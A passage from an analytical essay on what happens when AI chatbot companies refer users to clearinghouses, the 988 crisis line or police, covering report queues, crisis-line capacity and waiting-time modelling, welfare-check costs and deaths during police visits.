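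Most people would value rescuing a child at far more than $100,000. A higher value would justify many more doubtful reports, but only while investigators have time to read them all. Once there is a queue, each worthless report also delays a real one, and the harm from that delay can be as great as the value of the rescue.

Careful checking also costs the company money, while most of the benefit goes to the investigators. An employee who examines an image for ten minutes may be able to dismiss it or add details that help the police. The company may be blamed by name if the employee wrongly dismisses a real case, but nobody can say which sender caused the delay when a real report waits for months behind a million useless ones.

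Changes in the law affect the number of reports. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) says NCMEC attributes much of the 2025 increase to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that widened what platforms have to report. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* says reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 per cent after a ban on voluntary scanning took effect there in December 2020, until lawmakers made an exception. The exception expired in April 2026. Neither change shows how many reports were useless. The wider duty covers serious crimes such as child sex trafficking, and some of the missing European reports would surely have led to real offenders.

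The Connecticut counsellor had a similar reason to call the police, although she feared guilt more than a fine. If a law punished chatbot companies for failing to report a dangerous user but not for reporting a harmless one, the companies would have good reason to lower their thresholds for reporting. The extra reports would also be harder to check than reports about images, because an investigator can often tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it.

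### Why a single clearinghouse doesn't fix this

NCMEC gives platforms one place to send reports, so each company doesn't have to find the right police force. NCMEC can also match reports about the same person from different platforms. This doesn't change what companies gain or lose by sending a doubtful report, and it may lead them to send more doubtful reports by making reporting easier.

A clearinghouse also can't fill in facts that the sender left out. It can ask for them, but the company may have deleted the data or may take weeks to reply. If the clearinghouse throws out weak reports, it risks dismissing a real case, so its staff have the same reason as the companies to pass on anything doubtful, which moves the queue to the police. A triage body for chatbot threats would face the same problem unless companies also had something to lose by sending it poor reports.

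## Check whether crisis lines can take more people

Showing a user a crisis line's number is the mildest step a chatbot company can take, and it helps only if a counsellor answers. An investigator can return to a report after a month, but someone who texts a crisis line while thinking about suicide may give up after a few minutes.

### How busy 988 is

The 988 Lifeline receives more than 600,000 contacts a month, and since late 2025 the total has often been close to or above 700,000, according to *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. The line received 277,407 in June 2022, the last full month before the three-digit number opened. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports 23 per cent growth in the 2025 fiscal year. The service stayed fairly consistent that year, even though the federal agency that oversees it lost staff.

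Calls have fared better than texts and chats. The table gives GAO's figures for July 2022 to September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Monthly answer rate | Rose from 83% to 90% | Between 82% and 100% | Between 70% and 99% |
| Average wait, best and worst month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

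Officials blame the long waits in mid-2024 on a sudden rise in texts and chats. Answer rates fell again in the summer of 2025, when people sent more texts and conversations grew longer. A conversation by text or chat takes longer than a call, and some states don't staff these services around the clock. Chatbot users are likely to text or chat, so if a company shows them the 988 number, most of the contacts it adds may go to the services where 988 has the most trouble meeting demand.

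The Veterans Crisis Line, which people reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, has a steadier record. It answered 89 to 99 per cent of contacts in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs runs the line and employs its staff directly, while 988 relies on separate centres with very different budgets.

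### Where callers give up

People made about 500,000 calls to local 988 centres in July 2026, according to the state figures in the 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026). Local counsellors answered 86 per cent of them. Another 5 per cent went to a national backup centre. In the remaining 9 per cent, or about 47,000 calls, the caller hung up or lost the connection before either happened. Some of these callers had probably changed their minds or dialled by mistake.

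Texas did worst of the 50 states. Its centres answered 68 per cent of calls, and 19 per cent of callers hung up. Rhode Island answered 99 per cent, after an average wait of 1.6 seconds. The average wait in Texas was 49 seconds, but that covers only answered calls, so it leaves out the time callers waited before hanging up.

The differences are even larger for texts and chats. In September 2025, 12 states and territories had no local text or chat service. In the rest, local centres answered between 6 and 95 per cent of texts, with a median of 60 per cent. The national centres answer most of the messages that local centres miss.

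A state's crisis lines can also get worse quickly without a surge in demand. Georgia pays Carelon Behavioral Health, part of a large insurance company, $17 million a year to run its crisis lines. In 2025 Carelon dropped the subcontractor that managed staffing. Georgia's centres had been answering more than 80 per cent of 988 calls, but that fell to 73 per cent in March and 62 per cent in April, according to Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* The state's mental health commissioner complained to Carelon that 18 per cent of calls were ending before anyone answered, although the state allowed no more than 3 per cent.

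Georgia then changed its definition to exclude people who hung up within 30 seconds and calls that moved to a backup centre, which lowered the official rate without anyone answering more calls. The share of calls answered in the state recovered to 79 per cent by December and 86 per cent by July 2026. A line that loses staff may therefore need most of a year to recover, while a chatbot company can change within a day what it shows millions of users.

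### Too few counsellors, and uncertain money

*Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (Matthews, Holliday and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of leaders at 159 of the lifeline's 206 centres, conducted between May and July 2025. Of those who gave their ideal staffing level, 71 per cent said they were short of counsellors. In the whole sample, 89 per cent had difficulty finding money to hire, and about 80 per cent had difficulty recruiting and keeping staff.

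Directors have a reason to say they need more money, but only 9 per cent said it was very difficult to find enough staff for the contacts they received. This suggests the network is stretched but still working. About 83 per cent of centres also answered lines other than 988, such as local mental health numbers or 211, which helps people find food and housing. At those centres, 988 made up less than half of the work on average. If a chatbot sent them many more people, callers to the other lines, such as someone facing eviction, could also wait longer.

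The federal government pays for much of the network. GAO lists $635.7 million over five years for the national administrator and about $506 million for states to build up their local centres, under agreements that ended in 2025 and September 2026. Officials in one state said they would have to cut their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats without federal funds. The Texas Tribune reported that Texas relied on two federal grants for its $19 million a year.

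Only 12 states have passed a telephone fee to pay for 988, although 911 has long depended on such fees. Most of the 988 fees are less than 45 cents a month per line. KFF expects cuts to public health insurance to leave more people without care, which could lead more of them to turn to 988 as state budgets tighten.

### What happened when 70,000 contacts a month lost their own line

Until July 2025, young LGBTQ+ people who called 988 could press 3 to reach counsellors trained to help them. The service grew from 1,752 contacts in September 2022, its first month, to 69,571 in June 2025. The government closed it on 17 July, saying its funding had run out. Congress then set aside $33.1 million to restore it, and it reopened at the end of September 2026, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026).

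The closure is a rough test of how 988 handles extra work, because people who had used the service could still contact the general line. The network still answered about 90 per cent of calls that September. Answer rates for texts and chats were low from June to September, but they had begun to fall before the closure. The Texas Tribune reported that centres in Texas were already overburdened and that the loss of the option meant more work for everyone else.

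The closure is an imperfect test of the general line's capacity, because nobody knows how many of the LGBTQ service's 70,000 monthly contacts moved there. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line* (2026) notes that use of the service was still growing when it closed. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reports that use rebounded quickly after it reopened. Some of those callers had probably been using the general line during the closure, and others may have contacted nobody. A chatbot that had learned to tell gay teenagers to press 3 would have given them outdated instructions for 14 months.

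### How many contacts a chatbot could add

Suppose that 180,000 of the 1.35 million people in the weekly suicide example, or about 13 per cent, are in the United States, and that ChatGPT shows all of them the 988 number. That makes 780,000 signposts a month. The number of extra contacts depends on how many people act on them:

| Share who contact 988 | Extra contacts a month | Compared with 700,000 contacts | Compared with all texts and chats in September 2025 |
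|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,800 | 1% | 4% |
| 3% | 23,400 | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 78,000 | 11% | 37% |
| 20% | 156,000 | 22% | 73% |

If one in ten people followed the signpost, the extra load would be slightly larger than the LGBTQ+ service's load at its busiest. The last column assumes all of them used text or chat instead of calling, which is the worst case for those services. The American share is an assumption, and doubling it would double every figure in the table.

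One in ten is probably too high for the signposts that ChatGPT already shows. KFF's figures show that contacts rose 15 per cent in the year to March 2026, which is about 90,000 more a month if the total is now around 700,000. If one in ten were right, signposts from one chatbot would account for most of that growth. But officials in all 11 states that GAO interviewed credited advertising campaigns, and several also mentioned disasters and widely reported suicides. The comparison is loose, because ChatGPT was already showing some people the number a year earlier and still leaves it out of some conversations.

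People in crisis often don't call even when they know the number. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. In national surveys, most adults have heard of the line, but fewer understand when or how to use it. A chatbot could explain that counsellors will talk to people who aren't about to attempt suicide, which might persuade more people to call than giving the number alone. But referring someone who would have called 988 anyway doesn't add to the line's load.

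Signposts also reach people who aren't suicidal. With the error rates in the earlier example, the software would wrongly flag about 1.2 million American users a week. If 1 per cent of them contacted 988, that would add 52,000 contacts a month. Some of these would be a good use of a counsellor's time, since the line is open to anyone in emotional distress, but someone at greater risk may be waiting behind them.

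Part of the aim is for more people to contact crisis lines. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, counted 23.7 contacts per 1,000 Americans in 2024. They estimate that about 1.6 per cent of the population used the line that year, if each person contacted it one and a half times on average. By comparison, there were 53 emergency department visits with a mental health diagnosis per 1,000 adults. They conclude that many more people could use 988, especially in the South.

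Crisis lines would need more money to pay for extra counsellors. The $33.1 million for the LGBTQ+ service works out at about $40 per contact at June 2025 usage. At that rate, 78,000 extra contacts a month would cost about $37 million a year. The law that restored the service raised 988's overall funding by $15 million, according to K-12 Dive. The AI company that makes the referrals pays none of the cost, as was the case for burglar alarm companies before cities began to charge for false alarms.

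### Why a small rise can cause a long wait

An increase of 11 per cent sounds manageable, but waiting times don't rise in proportion to the number of calls. Call centres often plan their shifts with a formula called Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive at random, vary in length and wait until somebody answers. Let N be the number of counsellors, λ the number of calls an hour and μ the number of calls one counsellor can finish in an hour. Then a = λ/μ is the average number of counsellors who are busy. The chance P that a caller has to wait is

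P = Q / (S + Q), where Q = (aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − a)

and S is the sum of aᵏ / k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1. The average wait W, in hours, is

W = P / (Nμ − λ)

If a centre has 20 counsellors and its calls last 15 minutes on average, it can handle at most 80 calls an hour, or four per counsellor. The average call in the typical state was about a minute shorter in July 2026.

| Calls an hour | Time counsellors are busy | Callers who have to wait | Average wait |
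|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 16% | 29 seconds |
| 68 | 85% | 39% | 1.9 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 55% | 4.1 minutes |
| 76 | 95% | 76% | 11.3 minutes |

When calls rise by 12 per cent, from 68 to 76 an hour, the average wait becomes nearly six times as long. The centre has room for 12 more calls an hour at 68 but only four more at 76, so a queue that forms during a busy spell takes three times as long to clear. A caller is also about twice as likely to find everyone busy.

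How busy a centre already is matters as much as the size of the rise. A centre that takes 60 calls an hour could handle the same 12 per cent rise and still answer in under two minutes on average. An extra 78,000 contacts a month could therefore have almost no noticeable effect in Rhode Island but cause serious problems in Texas.

When counsellors are equally busy, callers wait longer at small centres than at large ones. Matthews and colleagues found an average of nine counsellors on a typical shift, and a few very large centres raise that average. If nine counsellors are busy 95 per cent of the time, the average wait is 28 minutes, compared with 11 minutes for a team of 20 that is equally busy.

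### Pooling, backup centres and hang-ups

Sharing calls between centres greatly shortens the wait, because with separate queues a caller may wait at one centre while a counsellor sits idle at another. If ten centres, each with 20 counsellors and each receiving 76 calls an hour, combined their queues, the average wait would fall from about 11 minutes to about half a minute without any new counsellors.

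The national backup centres already give 988 some of this benefit. A call in Texas moves to a national centre after about two minutes, so the caller doesn't wait 11 minutes for a local counsellor. The national centres work only in English, so people who ask for help in Spanish have no backup and can wait in the queue with no time limit.

Pooling works best when centres are busy at different times, so that one can help another. A change to a popular chatbot would reach users in every state at once, so it could make all the centres busy together. Smaller countries also have fewer counsellors to share a sudden increase in calls. Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, so its 9-8-8 line probably has far fewer counsellors.

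Erlang C also ignores callers who hang up. If 88 people an hour call a centre that can handle 80, the formula can't give an average wait, because the queue would grow forever. In practice, at least eight people an hour give up or move to another centre, and the rest may wait only a few minutes. This helps explain how 988 kept its average wait for calls under 40 seconds for three years while 10 to 17 per cent of calls went unanswered in the months at the start and end of that period. People who hang up and try again also count as new contacts, which makes demand look higher than it is.

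A chatbot company that watched only the published waiting times could therefore conclude that its referrals were doing no harm, even as more people gave up waiting. The share of people who disconnect, broken down by state and type of contact, would be a better warning sign.

The network can prepare for a rise in calls if it knows about it in advance. Before 988 started routing calls by the caller's location, its administrator estimated how much each state's call volume would change and met officials from the states that expected the largest increases. The administrator also forecasts call volume so that centres can schedule enough staff. A chatbot company could give the administrator similar notice by sharing how many users it expects to show the 988 number to in each state, and at what hours, without identifying anyone.

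### Whether contacting a crisis line helps

People who talk to a crisis counsellor often feel better by the end. Toro Ruilowa, Chea and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization and Operational Performance of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, summarise earlier studies in which callers reported better moods, less urgent suicidal thoughts and more hope during the call. Studies of crisis chats, which are more relevant to chatbot users, have found similar improvements. According to Healthbeat, in a study of 988's predecessor, most of the suicidal callers interviewed later said the call had helped stop them from killing themselves.

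Most of these studies had no comparison group. People tend to call at their worst moment, so many would have felt somewhat better an hour later without the call. Follow-up interviews also leave out anyone who died, and people who found the call useless may be less willing to talk to a researcher. Toro Ruilowa and colleagues say the research doesn't settle whether the benefit lasts. The studies are still reasonable evidence that counsellors calm people down, which may be what someone in a short suicidal crisis needs to get through the night.

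About 4,400 fewer Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide after 988 opened than researchers had projected from earlier trends, a difference of 11 per cent, according to PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026). In the states that used 988 most, the difference was 18 per cent. PolicyLab, a research centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, calls this strong early evidence that the line saved lives, but acknowledges that it doesn't prove that 988 caused the difference.

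The pattern across states makes the result more convincing, since a national change such as the end of the pandemic should have affected every state. But the states where people use 988 most may also have spent more on clinics and mobile crisis teams. The projection also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. If youth suicides were about to fall for some other reason, the estimated effect of 988 would include that fall.

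The total number of suicides across all ages was about the same in 2025 as in 2023, although contacts with 988 kept rising. If 988 had cut suicides by 11 per cent at every age, there should have been about 5,000 fewer a year, unless the number would otherwise have risen. Perhaps 988 helps younger people more, or something else caused part of the 11 per cent reduction.

This evidence applies better to signposting than to other AI referrals, because the people in these studies also chose to call. People who call because of an on-screen prompt may be less distressed than those who looked for the number themselves, and so may benefit less. They may also include people who would never have looked for the number.

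The length of a call affects both the person on the line and everyone waiting. Kaitlin Cooke began calling Georgia's crisis line in 2018, when she was thinking about suicide. She told Healthbeat that counsellors talked to her for at least 45 minutes each time and that she might not have survived without them. Forty-five minutes is about three times as long as a typical 988 call. In the queue example, at 76 calls an hour, cutting the average call from 15 minutes to 12 would reduce the wait from 11 minutes to less than half a minute. A manager with a long queue would be tempted to shorten calls, and could measure the shorter wait much more easily than any harm to someone like Cooke.

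## Check what police can absorb and what a police visit does

A crisis counsellor can help someone from a desk. When a referral goes to the police, a dispatcher has to take the details and officers have to travel to the person's home. If the referral is wrong, the dispatcher and officers have less time for other callers, and police arrive at the home of someone who never asked for help.

### Dispatchers

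Many American 911 centres don't have enough people to take calls. The IAED (2023), which sets standards for emergency dispatch, helped survey 774 centres about their vacancies. Murray (2026), in *Combating The 911 Staffing Crisis*, reports that at 36 per cent of these centres, more than 30 per cent of posts were empty. Hiring has become slightly easier since then. In a 2025 survey described by EMS1, a trade news site, 74 per cent of centres had open positions, down from 82 per cent a year earlier. That measure is looser, because it includes large centres with only one vacancy.

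A company that wants to report a user in another state can't simply dial 911, so it will probably ring the local agency's non-emergency number, where its call joins many routine ones. In a survey covered by Route Fifty's *911 call centers cope with more calls, fewer workers* (2024), centres said that administrative calls made up 60 to 75 per cent of their volume. Dispatchers answer emergency lines first, so a referral the company considers urgent may wait behind less urgent calls. The dispatcher also has to check that the caller really works for an AI company, since hoaxers sometimes invent threats to get armed police sent to somebody's home.

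### How long one visit takes

The best figures on police time come from England, where police now decline many requests to check on people. *Right Care, Right Person* (2024), an evaluation of this policy by two government departments, compares five police forces before and after they adopted it. The table covers "concern for safety" incidents, in which someone is worried about another person. The last column gives the hours saved per visit avoided.

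| Force | Share of all incidents before the policy | Fewer visits a month | Officer-hours saved a month | Officer-hours per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essex | 7.1% | 621 | 4,840 | 7.8 |
| Metropolitan Police (London) | 5.7% | 6,046 | 18,910 | 3.1 |
| Northamptonshire | 18.3% | 90 | 1,030 | 11.4 |
| South Yorkshire | 11.3% | 662 | 3,390 | 5.1 |
| Thames Valley | 10.9% | 611 | 2,490 | 4.1 |

A visit therefore takes between 3 and 11 officer-hours. The evaluators assumed that two officers attend, so a pair is away for between one and a half and six hours. Some of the range probably comes from poor records, since some forces cannot accurately log the time officers spend at a scene.

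These averages include visits in which officers found someone very ill and waited with them in hospital. A national review estimated that police in England and Wales spend 800,000 hours a year waiting with mental health patients. A check on somebody who answers the door and is plainly fine takes much less time, but one on somebody who isn't home may take longer because the officers have to decide whether to keep looking.

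By these figures, one welfare check takes as much police time as 5 to 17 false burglar alarms in the United States, where each alarm takes two officers about 20 minutes. The welfare check figures come from another country, and American officers may finish their checks sooner.

Other callers wait longer while officers handle a referral. Suppose a town has two patrol cars and receives one urgent call every two hours on average. If one car spends two hours on a mistaken referral, there is about a 26 per cent chance that two or more urgent calls will come in while only the other car is free. The officers handling the referral could interrupt a routine check to answer the second call, but they couldn't easily leave someone they were guarding in an emergency department.

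At the current volume, AI referrals take up almost no police time. If each referral took four officer-hours, OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter would occupy about two full-time officers worldwide. Police probably spend longer on a credible threat to kill someone, but even at ten times as long the total would be small.

Police could not, by contrast, handle the suicide referrals. In the earlier example, staff passed on about 1.5 million people a week worldwide, about 206,000 of them in the United States. If police visited all of the Americans and spent four officer-hours on each, the visits would occupy about 24,000 officers full-time, and about 7,000 of those officers would be checking on people the software had flagged by mistake. OpenAI does not send these cases to police, and cites privacy as its reason.

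### The warning before the Parkland shooting

Reports of threats of violence in the United States often go first to the FBI, as in the Brazilian and Snapchat cases. Its National Threat Operations Center in West Virginia takes tips from the public by phone and online. Staff search the bureau's records for the person named, then either close the tip or send it to an FBI field office or the local police.

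In January 2018, someone close to Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line and said that Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. The FBI already had a report of a YouTube comment under his name about becoming a school shooter. Staff closed the new tip without sending it to the Miami field office. Less than six weeks later, Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, and the FBI admitted that its staff had not followed procedure.

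The caller knew Cruz personally and gave the FBI his name, a motive and a likely target, which is more than an AI company can usually offer. So the FBI didn't lack information about Cruz, and more tips about other people could only have made the warnings about him harder to pick out. A chatbot company's report about Cruz himself might have helped, because a third warning from an unrelated source is harder to dismiss.

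A few hundred carefully reviewed reports a year would barely change the centre's workload. But 500 of the roughly 580 reports in the earlier violence example concerned harmless people, and staff may start to close such reports quickly, just as police learned to delay responding to burglar alarms.

### Why English police started to decline welfare checks

Humberside Police, in the north of England, developed Right Care, Right Person over three years from 2019. According to Professional Security's *Right person right care*, the kinds of calls the policy covers made up 11 per cent of the force's demand and had risen by 27 per cent in two years. The police and health services worked out who had the legal duty towards each group of callers, and the police agreed that they would always respond to a risk to life.

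Under the Right Care Right Person policy, police go to a call if they need to investigate a crime or if someone faces a real and immediate risk of death or serious harm. Otherwise the call handler directs the caller to a health or social care service. Police forces across England and Wales agreed in December 2022 to adopt the policy. In London, officers no longer check on people who have missed a health appointment or may not have taken their medication, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Londoners getting better police service with Right Care Right Person*.

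The policy seems to save police time. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, puts the saving at about 370,000 hours a year across the five forces. That is twelve times the sum of the monthly savings in the table, so it holds only if the early results lasted, and London's figure covers only the first three months. A widely quoted estimate of a million hours a year for all forces is even less reliable, because it extrapolates from Humberside alone. Crest Advisory's *Right care right person right approach* calls it a rough estimate and notes that detentions in Humberside had fallen by 13 per cent, which may account for some of the time saved there.

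Some of the fall in concern-for-safety visits in Thames Valley may be due to incidents being labelled differently. Officers there made about 5,500 fewer of these visits over nine months than in the same months a year earlier, but about 5,600 more visits to incidents that call handlers had tagged as mental health. The evaluators attribute the extra tags to training. One incident can fall into both groups, so the figures don't prove that the visits were merely relabelled. In London, South Yorkshire and Northamptonshire, both kinds of visit fell.

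The evaluation had no comparison group of forces without the policy, and it did not measure what happened to the people police declined to visit. Health and social care staff told the researchers they lacked the capacity to take over the work. Community Care's *AMHPs voice safety concerns over police withdrawal from mental health incidents* reports that in some areas the professionals who assess people for detention now work in pairs because police no longer come with them.

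Police staff described other agencies trying to hand over responsibility. Schools and social services often rang on Friday afternoons because, as one employee put it, they "don't want that risk on them" over the weekend. In one case, an ambulance service told police that someone at a care home had wielded a knife. When the police rang back, they learned that someone was cooking with a butter knife.

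An AI company would have the same temptation, because it knows about a possible danger, would like someone else to be responsible for it, and could soon learn which words get police to send a car. If police came to distrust the company's descriptions, they would respond more slowly to the accurate ones too.

### Four calls about Sophie Cotton

Sophie Cotton was 24 and had a long history of mental illness. On 6 January 2025 she missed a visit with her children, which her family said she never did. *Sophie Cotton* (Sutton, 2025), the coroner's report on her death, describes what happened next.

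A social worker rang Durham's police at 3.46 p.m. to say that nobody was answering the door, Cotton's phone was off, her dog was inside, and she had attempted suicide many times. The call handler applied Right Care, Right Person, declined to send anyone and suggested an ambulance. Cotton's mother rang 999 at 4.38 and was told to try the non-emergency number. She rang it six minutes later and told the call handler, who had asked, that there was a real and immediate risk to her daughter's life. The handler still declined to send anyone and advised her to contact the mental health crisis team or the health service's 111 line. A social worker made a fourth call at 4.57, and the handler couldn't say whether anyone would come. Very soon after, the family forced their way in and found Cotton dead.

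A visit after the first call might still have been too late, since nobody had spoken to her for two days, but the call handlers didn't know that. Sutton objected that police had refused to attend even after a relative told them there was an immediate risk to life. She also pointed out that a mental health crisis team has no power to enter a locked home and would have needed the police anyway. The Durham Police and Crime Commissioner (2025) replied that a review had found no significant failings in how the force used the policy. If that is right, the call handlers made no serious mistake and the policy was at fault.

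Other coroners' reports published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describe similar gaps. In *Paul Alexander*, police passed a midnight call about a man with paranoid schizophrenia to the ambulance service, which sent nobody because it had no location for him. He died of cold water immersion. *Peter Ramsden* is about a man nobody had seen for two months. Paramedics went to his home but had no power to enter, and police did not get involved. He had been dead for several weeks, so a police visit would not have saved him. In *Lisa Taylor-Penny*, a third coroner worried that call handlers were treating the policy as "tramlines not guidelines".

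Four deaths in Costessey, near Norwich, are weaker evidence against Right Care, Right Person than they may seem, because Norfolk's police said that the policy was not yet in effect. Shortly before 6 a.m. on 19 January 2024, a man there rang 999 and said that he "had a knife and had lost the plot", according to the BBC's *Disciplinary over 999 call before man killed family*. The call handler, who had trained in the policy, referred him to 111. The IOPC (2024), which investigates complaints against the police, confirmed that no officers went until a dog walker rang about an hour later. By then the man and three other people in the house were dead. The force then delayed the policy's introduction. The BBC's *Costessey deaths* reports that reviewers later expected most people covered by the policy to get a better service from it.

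These reports can't show whether the policy has increased deaths overall. Coroners write them about people who died, and no similar reports cover people who got better help from a nurse than they would have from a police officer. South Yorkshire Police alone declined about 491 incidents a month under the policy, so some deaths would follow even if the policy were safe. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow people police declined to visit and compare them with similar people police did visit. The police chiefs' council has said it is "closely monitoring" coroners' comments (quoted in Patient Safety Learning, 2025).

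Many AI referrals would fail the English test. A company that has read a few alarming messages can rarely say that the danger is immediate, and it may not have the user's address. English police might therefore refer the company to a health service, which could not find the user or enter the home.

### How often police kill someone they came to check on

Police in the United States killed at least 1,314 people in 2025, according to *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) by Campaign Zero, an advocacy group that compiles a database from news reports and official records. About one in five (260) had shown symptoms of mental illness, and in 231 of those cases somebody had called for help or flagged down an officer. Police killed 116 people after responding to erratic behaviour or a mental health crisis, according to Davis Vanguard's *Mapping Police Violence* (2026), which draws on the same database.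 The rest of the 231 deaths presumably followed calls about something else, such as a domestic dispute.

The risk per visit can't be calculated from the 116 deaths because the United States has no national count of visits. Police would kill someone in about one in 8,600 visits if they make a million visits of this kind a year, or about one in 86,000 if they make ten million.

Inconsistent labels add to the uncertainty. A dispatcher may record a call about a suicidal man with a gun as a weapons complaint, and a journalist may later describe the same incident as a mental health crisis. If the man dies, his death and the police visit would then be counted in different categories.

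In *Mental and behavioral health characteristics among individuals injuriously shot by police*, Ward, Fix and colleagues (2025) reviewed news reports and public records on 10,615 people whom American police shot and injured or killed from 2015 to 2020. They found signs of mental illness or substance use in 2,454 cases, or 23 per cent. In that group, 563 shootings began as a response to a suicidal or behavioural crisis and 91 as a wellbeing check. That is about 15 people a year shot after a wellbeing check, not counting anyone in whom the reviewers saw no such signs.

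Ward and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the 2,454 people had threatened or attacked others, for example by charging at officers. About half had a gun and a quarter had a knife. But 10 per cent had shown only suicidal or self-harming behaviour, and half of the shootings happened in a private home.

Someone sitting quietly at home and typing about suicide is therefore probably at lower risk than the average person in these databases. Users who threaten others, the group OpenAI refers to police, may be at higher risk.

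The suicide example gives a rough idea of how many suicides visits would have to prevent to outweigh the deaths they cause. At the rates above, police would kill between about 0.1 and 1.2 people in 10,000 extra visits. Of 10,000 people referred in that example, about 20 would die by suicide within a year. The visits would prevent more deaths than they caused if they prevented more than one in 17 of those suicides at the higher rate of police killings, or one in 170 at the lower rate.

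That is harder than it may sound, because a visit can stop only an attempt that is about to happen, and most of the 20 would die weeks or months later. The calculation also leaves out injuries, frightening encounters and forced trips to hospital, which are all far more common than deaths.

### Injuries short of death

Nobody has a full count of the people American police shoot but don't kill. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* estimates several hundred a year, possibly more than a thousand. Counts of shootings also leave out people hurt by fists, batons, dogs or stun guns. The California Department of Justice (2026) recorded 619 serious use-of-force incidents in 2025, and a gun was fired in 242 of them.

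In California's figures, at most 44 of the incidents, about 7 per cent, began with a medical, mental health or welfare call. Most began with a response to suspected crime. This suggests that serious force is uncommon at welfare checks, but the state doesn't report how many such calls police answered, so the rate per call is again unknown. The figures also exclude cases in which officers handcuff or push someone without seriously injuring them.

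### Race, diagnosis and disability

Police killed Black Americans at 2.6 times the rate of white Americans in 2025, according to Campaign Zero. The rates for Native Americans and for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders were even higher. The Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander population is small, however, and its rate is based on nine deaths. These figures cover all police killings, not only those that began with concern for someone's welfare.

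Ward and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the people shot in incidents involving mental health or substance use were Black, compared with 23 per cent in other shootings. The researchers relied heavily on news coverage, and they suggest that reporters may mention mental illness more readily when the person shot is white. Lower rates of psychiatric diagnosis among Black Americans could also explain some of the gap, and race was unknown in a fifth of the mental health cases. For these reasons, the figures do not show that Black people are safer when they are ill.

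A diagnosis can itself make an officer more wary. Ward and colleagues cite research suggesting that some officers expect people with psychosis to be dangerous and mistake confusion for aggression. *The weaponization of medicine*, a review of care for early psychosis, argues that young Black people with psychotic symptoms face stereotypes about both race and psychosis. *Who you gonna call?*, an Australian study of police reports about people with psychosis, found that most encounters involved no violence. It also notes that people who are mentally ill are more likely to resist police commands, which makes force more likely.

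Physical and developmental disabilities can cause the same misunderstanding. A deaf person may not answer a shouted order, and an autistic person may pull away when an officer takes hold of an arm. A chatbot company might know about such a condition from earlier conversations. Telling police about it could prevent an injury, but would also reveal something the user had never agreed to share.

Mentally ill people were also more likely to die when police shot them. In Ward and colleagues' data, 67 per cent died, compared with 52 per cent of others, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for weapons and other circumstances. Reporters may look harder into the histories of people who died than of those who were wounded, which would exaggerate the difference.

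### What police can do that nobody else can

Sophie Cotton's mother told the call handler that police had intervened in her daughter's earlier suicide attempts, and the social worker said that officers had once broken down Sophie's door. If a person has stopped answering, someone may have to force entry, and the paramedics and crisis teams in the English cases had no power to do so.

Police can also search for people. In one case from the evaluation, someone rang 999 with suicidal thoughts but could not be found. A mental health nurse on patrol with officers checked the caller's history, and a police helicopter helped find the location and pass it to an ambulance crew.

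A police visit may also help if officers remove a weapon. Ward and colleagues recommend extreme risk protection orders, which let a court temporarily take guns from a dangerous or suicidal person. About half of the people shot in mental health incidents had a gun, so an earlier order could protect both the person and the officers who come later. A chat log could support the application for an order. But the removal has to last, and in Tumbler Ridge the owner of the seized firearms petitioned to get them back.

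Police departments often try to make visits safer with crisis intervention training, which teaches officers to recognise mental illness and calm people down, but the evidence for it is disappointing. Trained officers feel more confident, but Ward and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the usual course may not change their expectation that people with mental illness are dangerous. An officer who is more confident but still expects violence won't necessarily use less force.

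Having a clinician present might help more, but it rarely happens. Ward and colleagues found a clinician or other non-police responder at 21 of the 2,454 shootings, or about 1 per cent. Clinicians attend few dangerous calls, so this low figure doesn't prove that they prevent shootings.

Police often have nowhere to send the person. *Mental health and routine police work*, a review of earlier research, describes officers waiting a long time for mental health services and feeling that arrest or detention was the only way to resolve the situation. A visit may therefore end in detention because no mental health service is available, even if the person isn't dangerous.

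### When a crisis line sends the police

Showing users a crisis line's number can also lead to police visits. Across the states that reported to NRI, an average of 1.4 per cent of crisis contacts led to a police response. At that rate, if a chatbot's signposts added 78,000 contacts a month, as in the second-highest row of the earlier table, they would lead to about 1,100 police visits a month. Even 7,800 extra contacts would lead to about 110 visits, compared with the roughly 67 referrals a month that OpenAI makes directly to police worldwide.

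The true number may be lower, because people who follow a prompt on a screen may be in less danger than those who look up a hotline themselves. But a company can't assume that giving someone a hotline number will keep police from visiting them. If the Lifeline's records are a guide, about half of the visits would happen without the person's consent.

The 988 network allows counselors to call emergency services without the caller's consent as a last resort. The case for this rule is strongest when someone has already taken an overdose and may be unable to consent. Trans Lifeline, which runs a peer support line and doesn't call emergency services without consent, objects that police can hurt the caller and that fear of police keeps people from calling.

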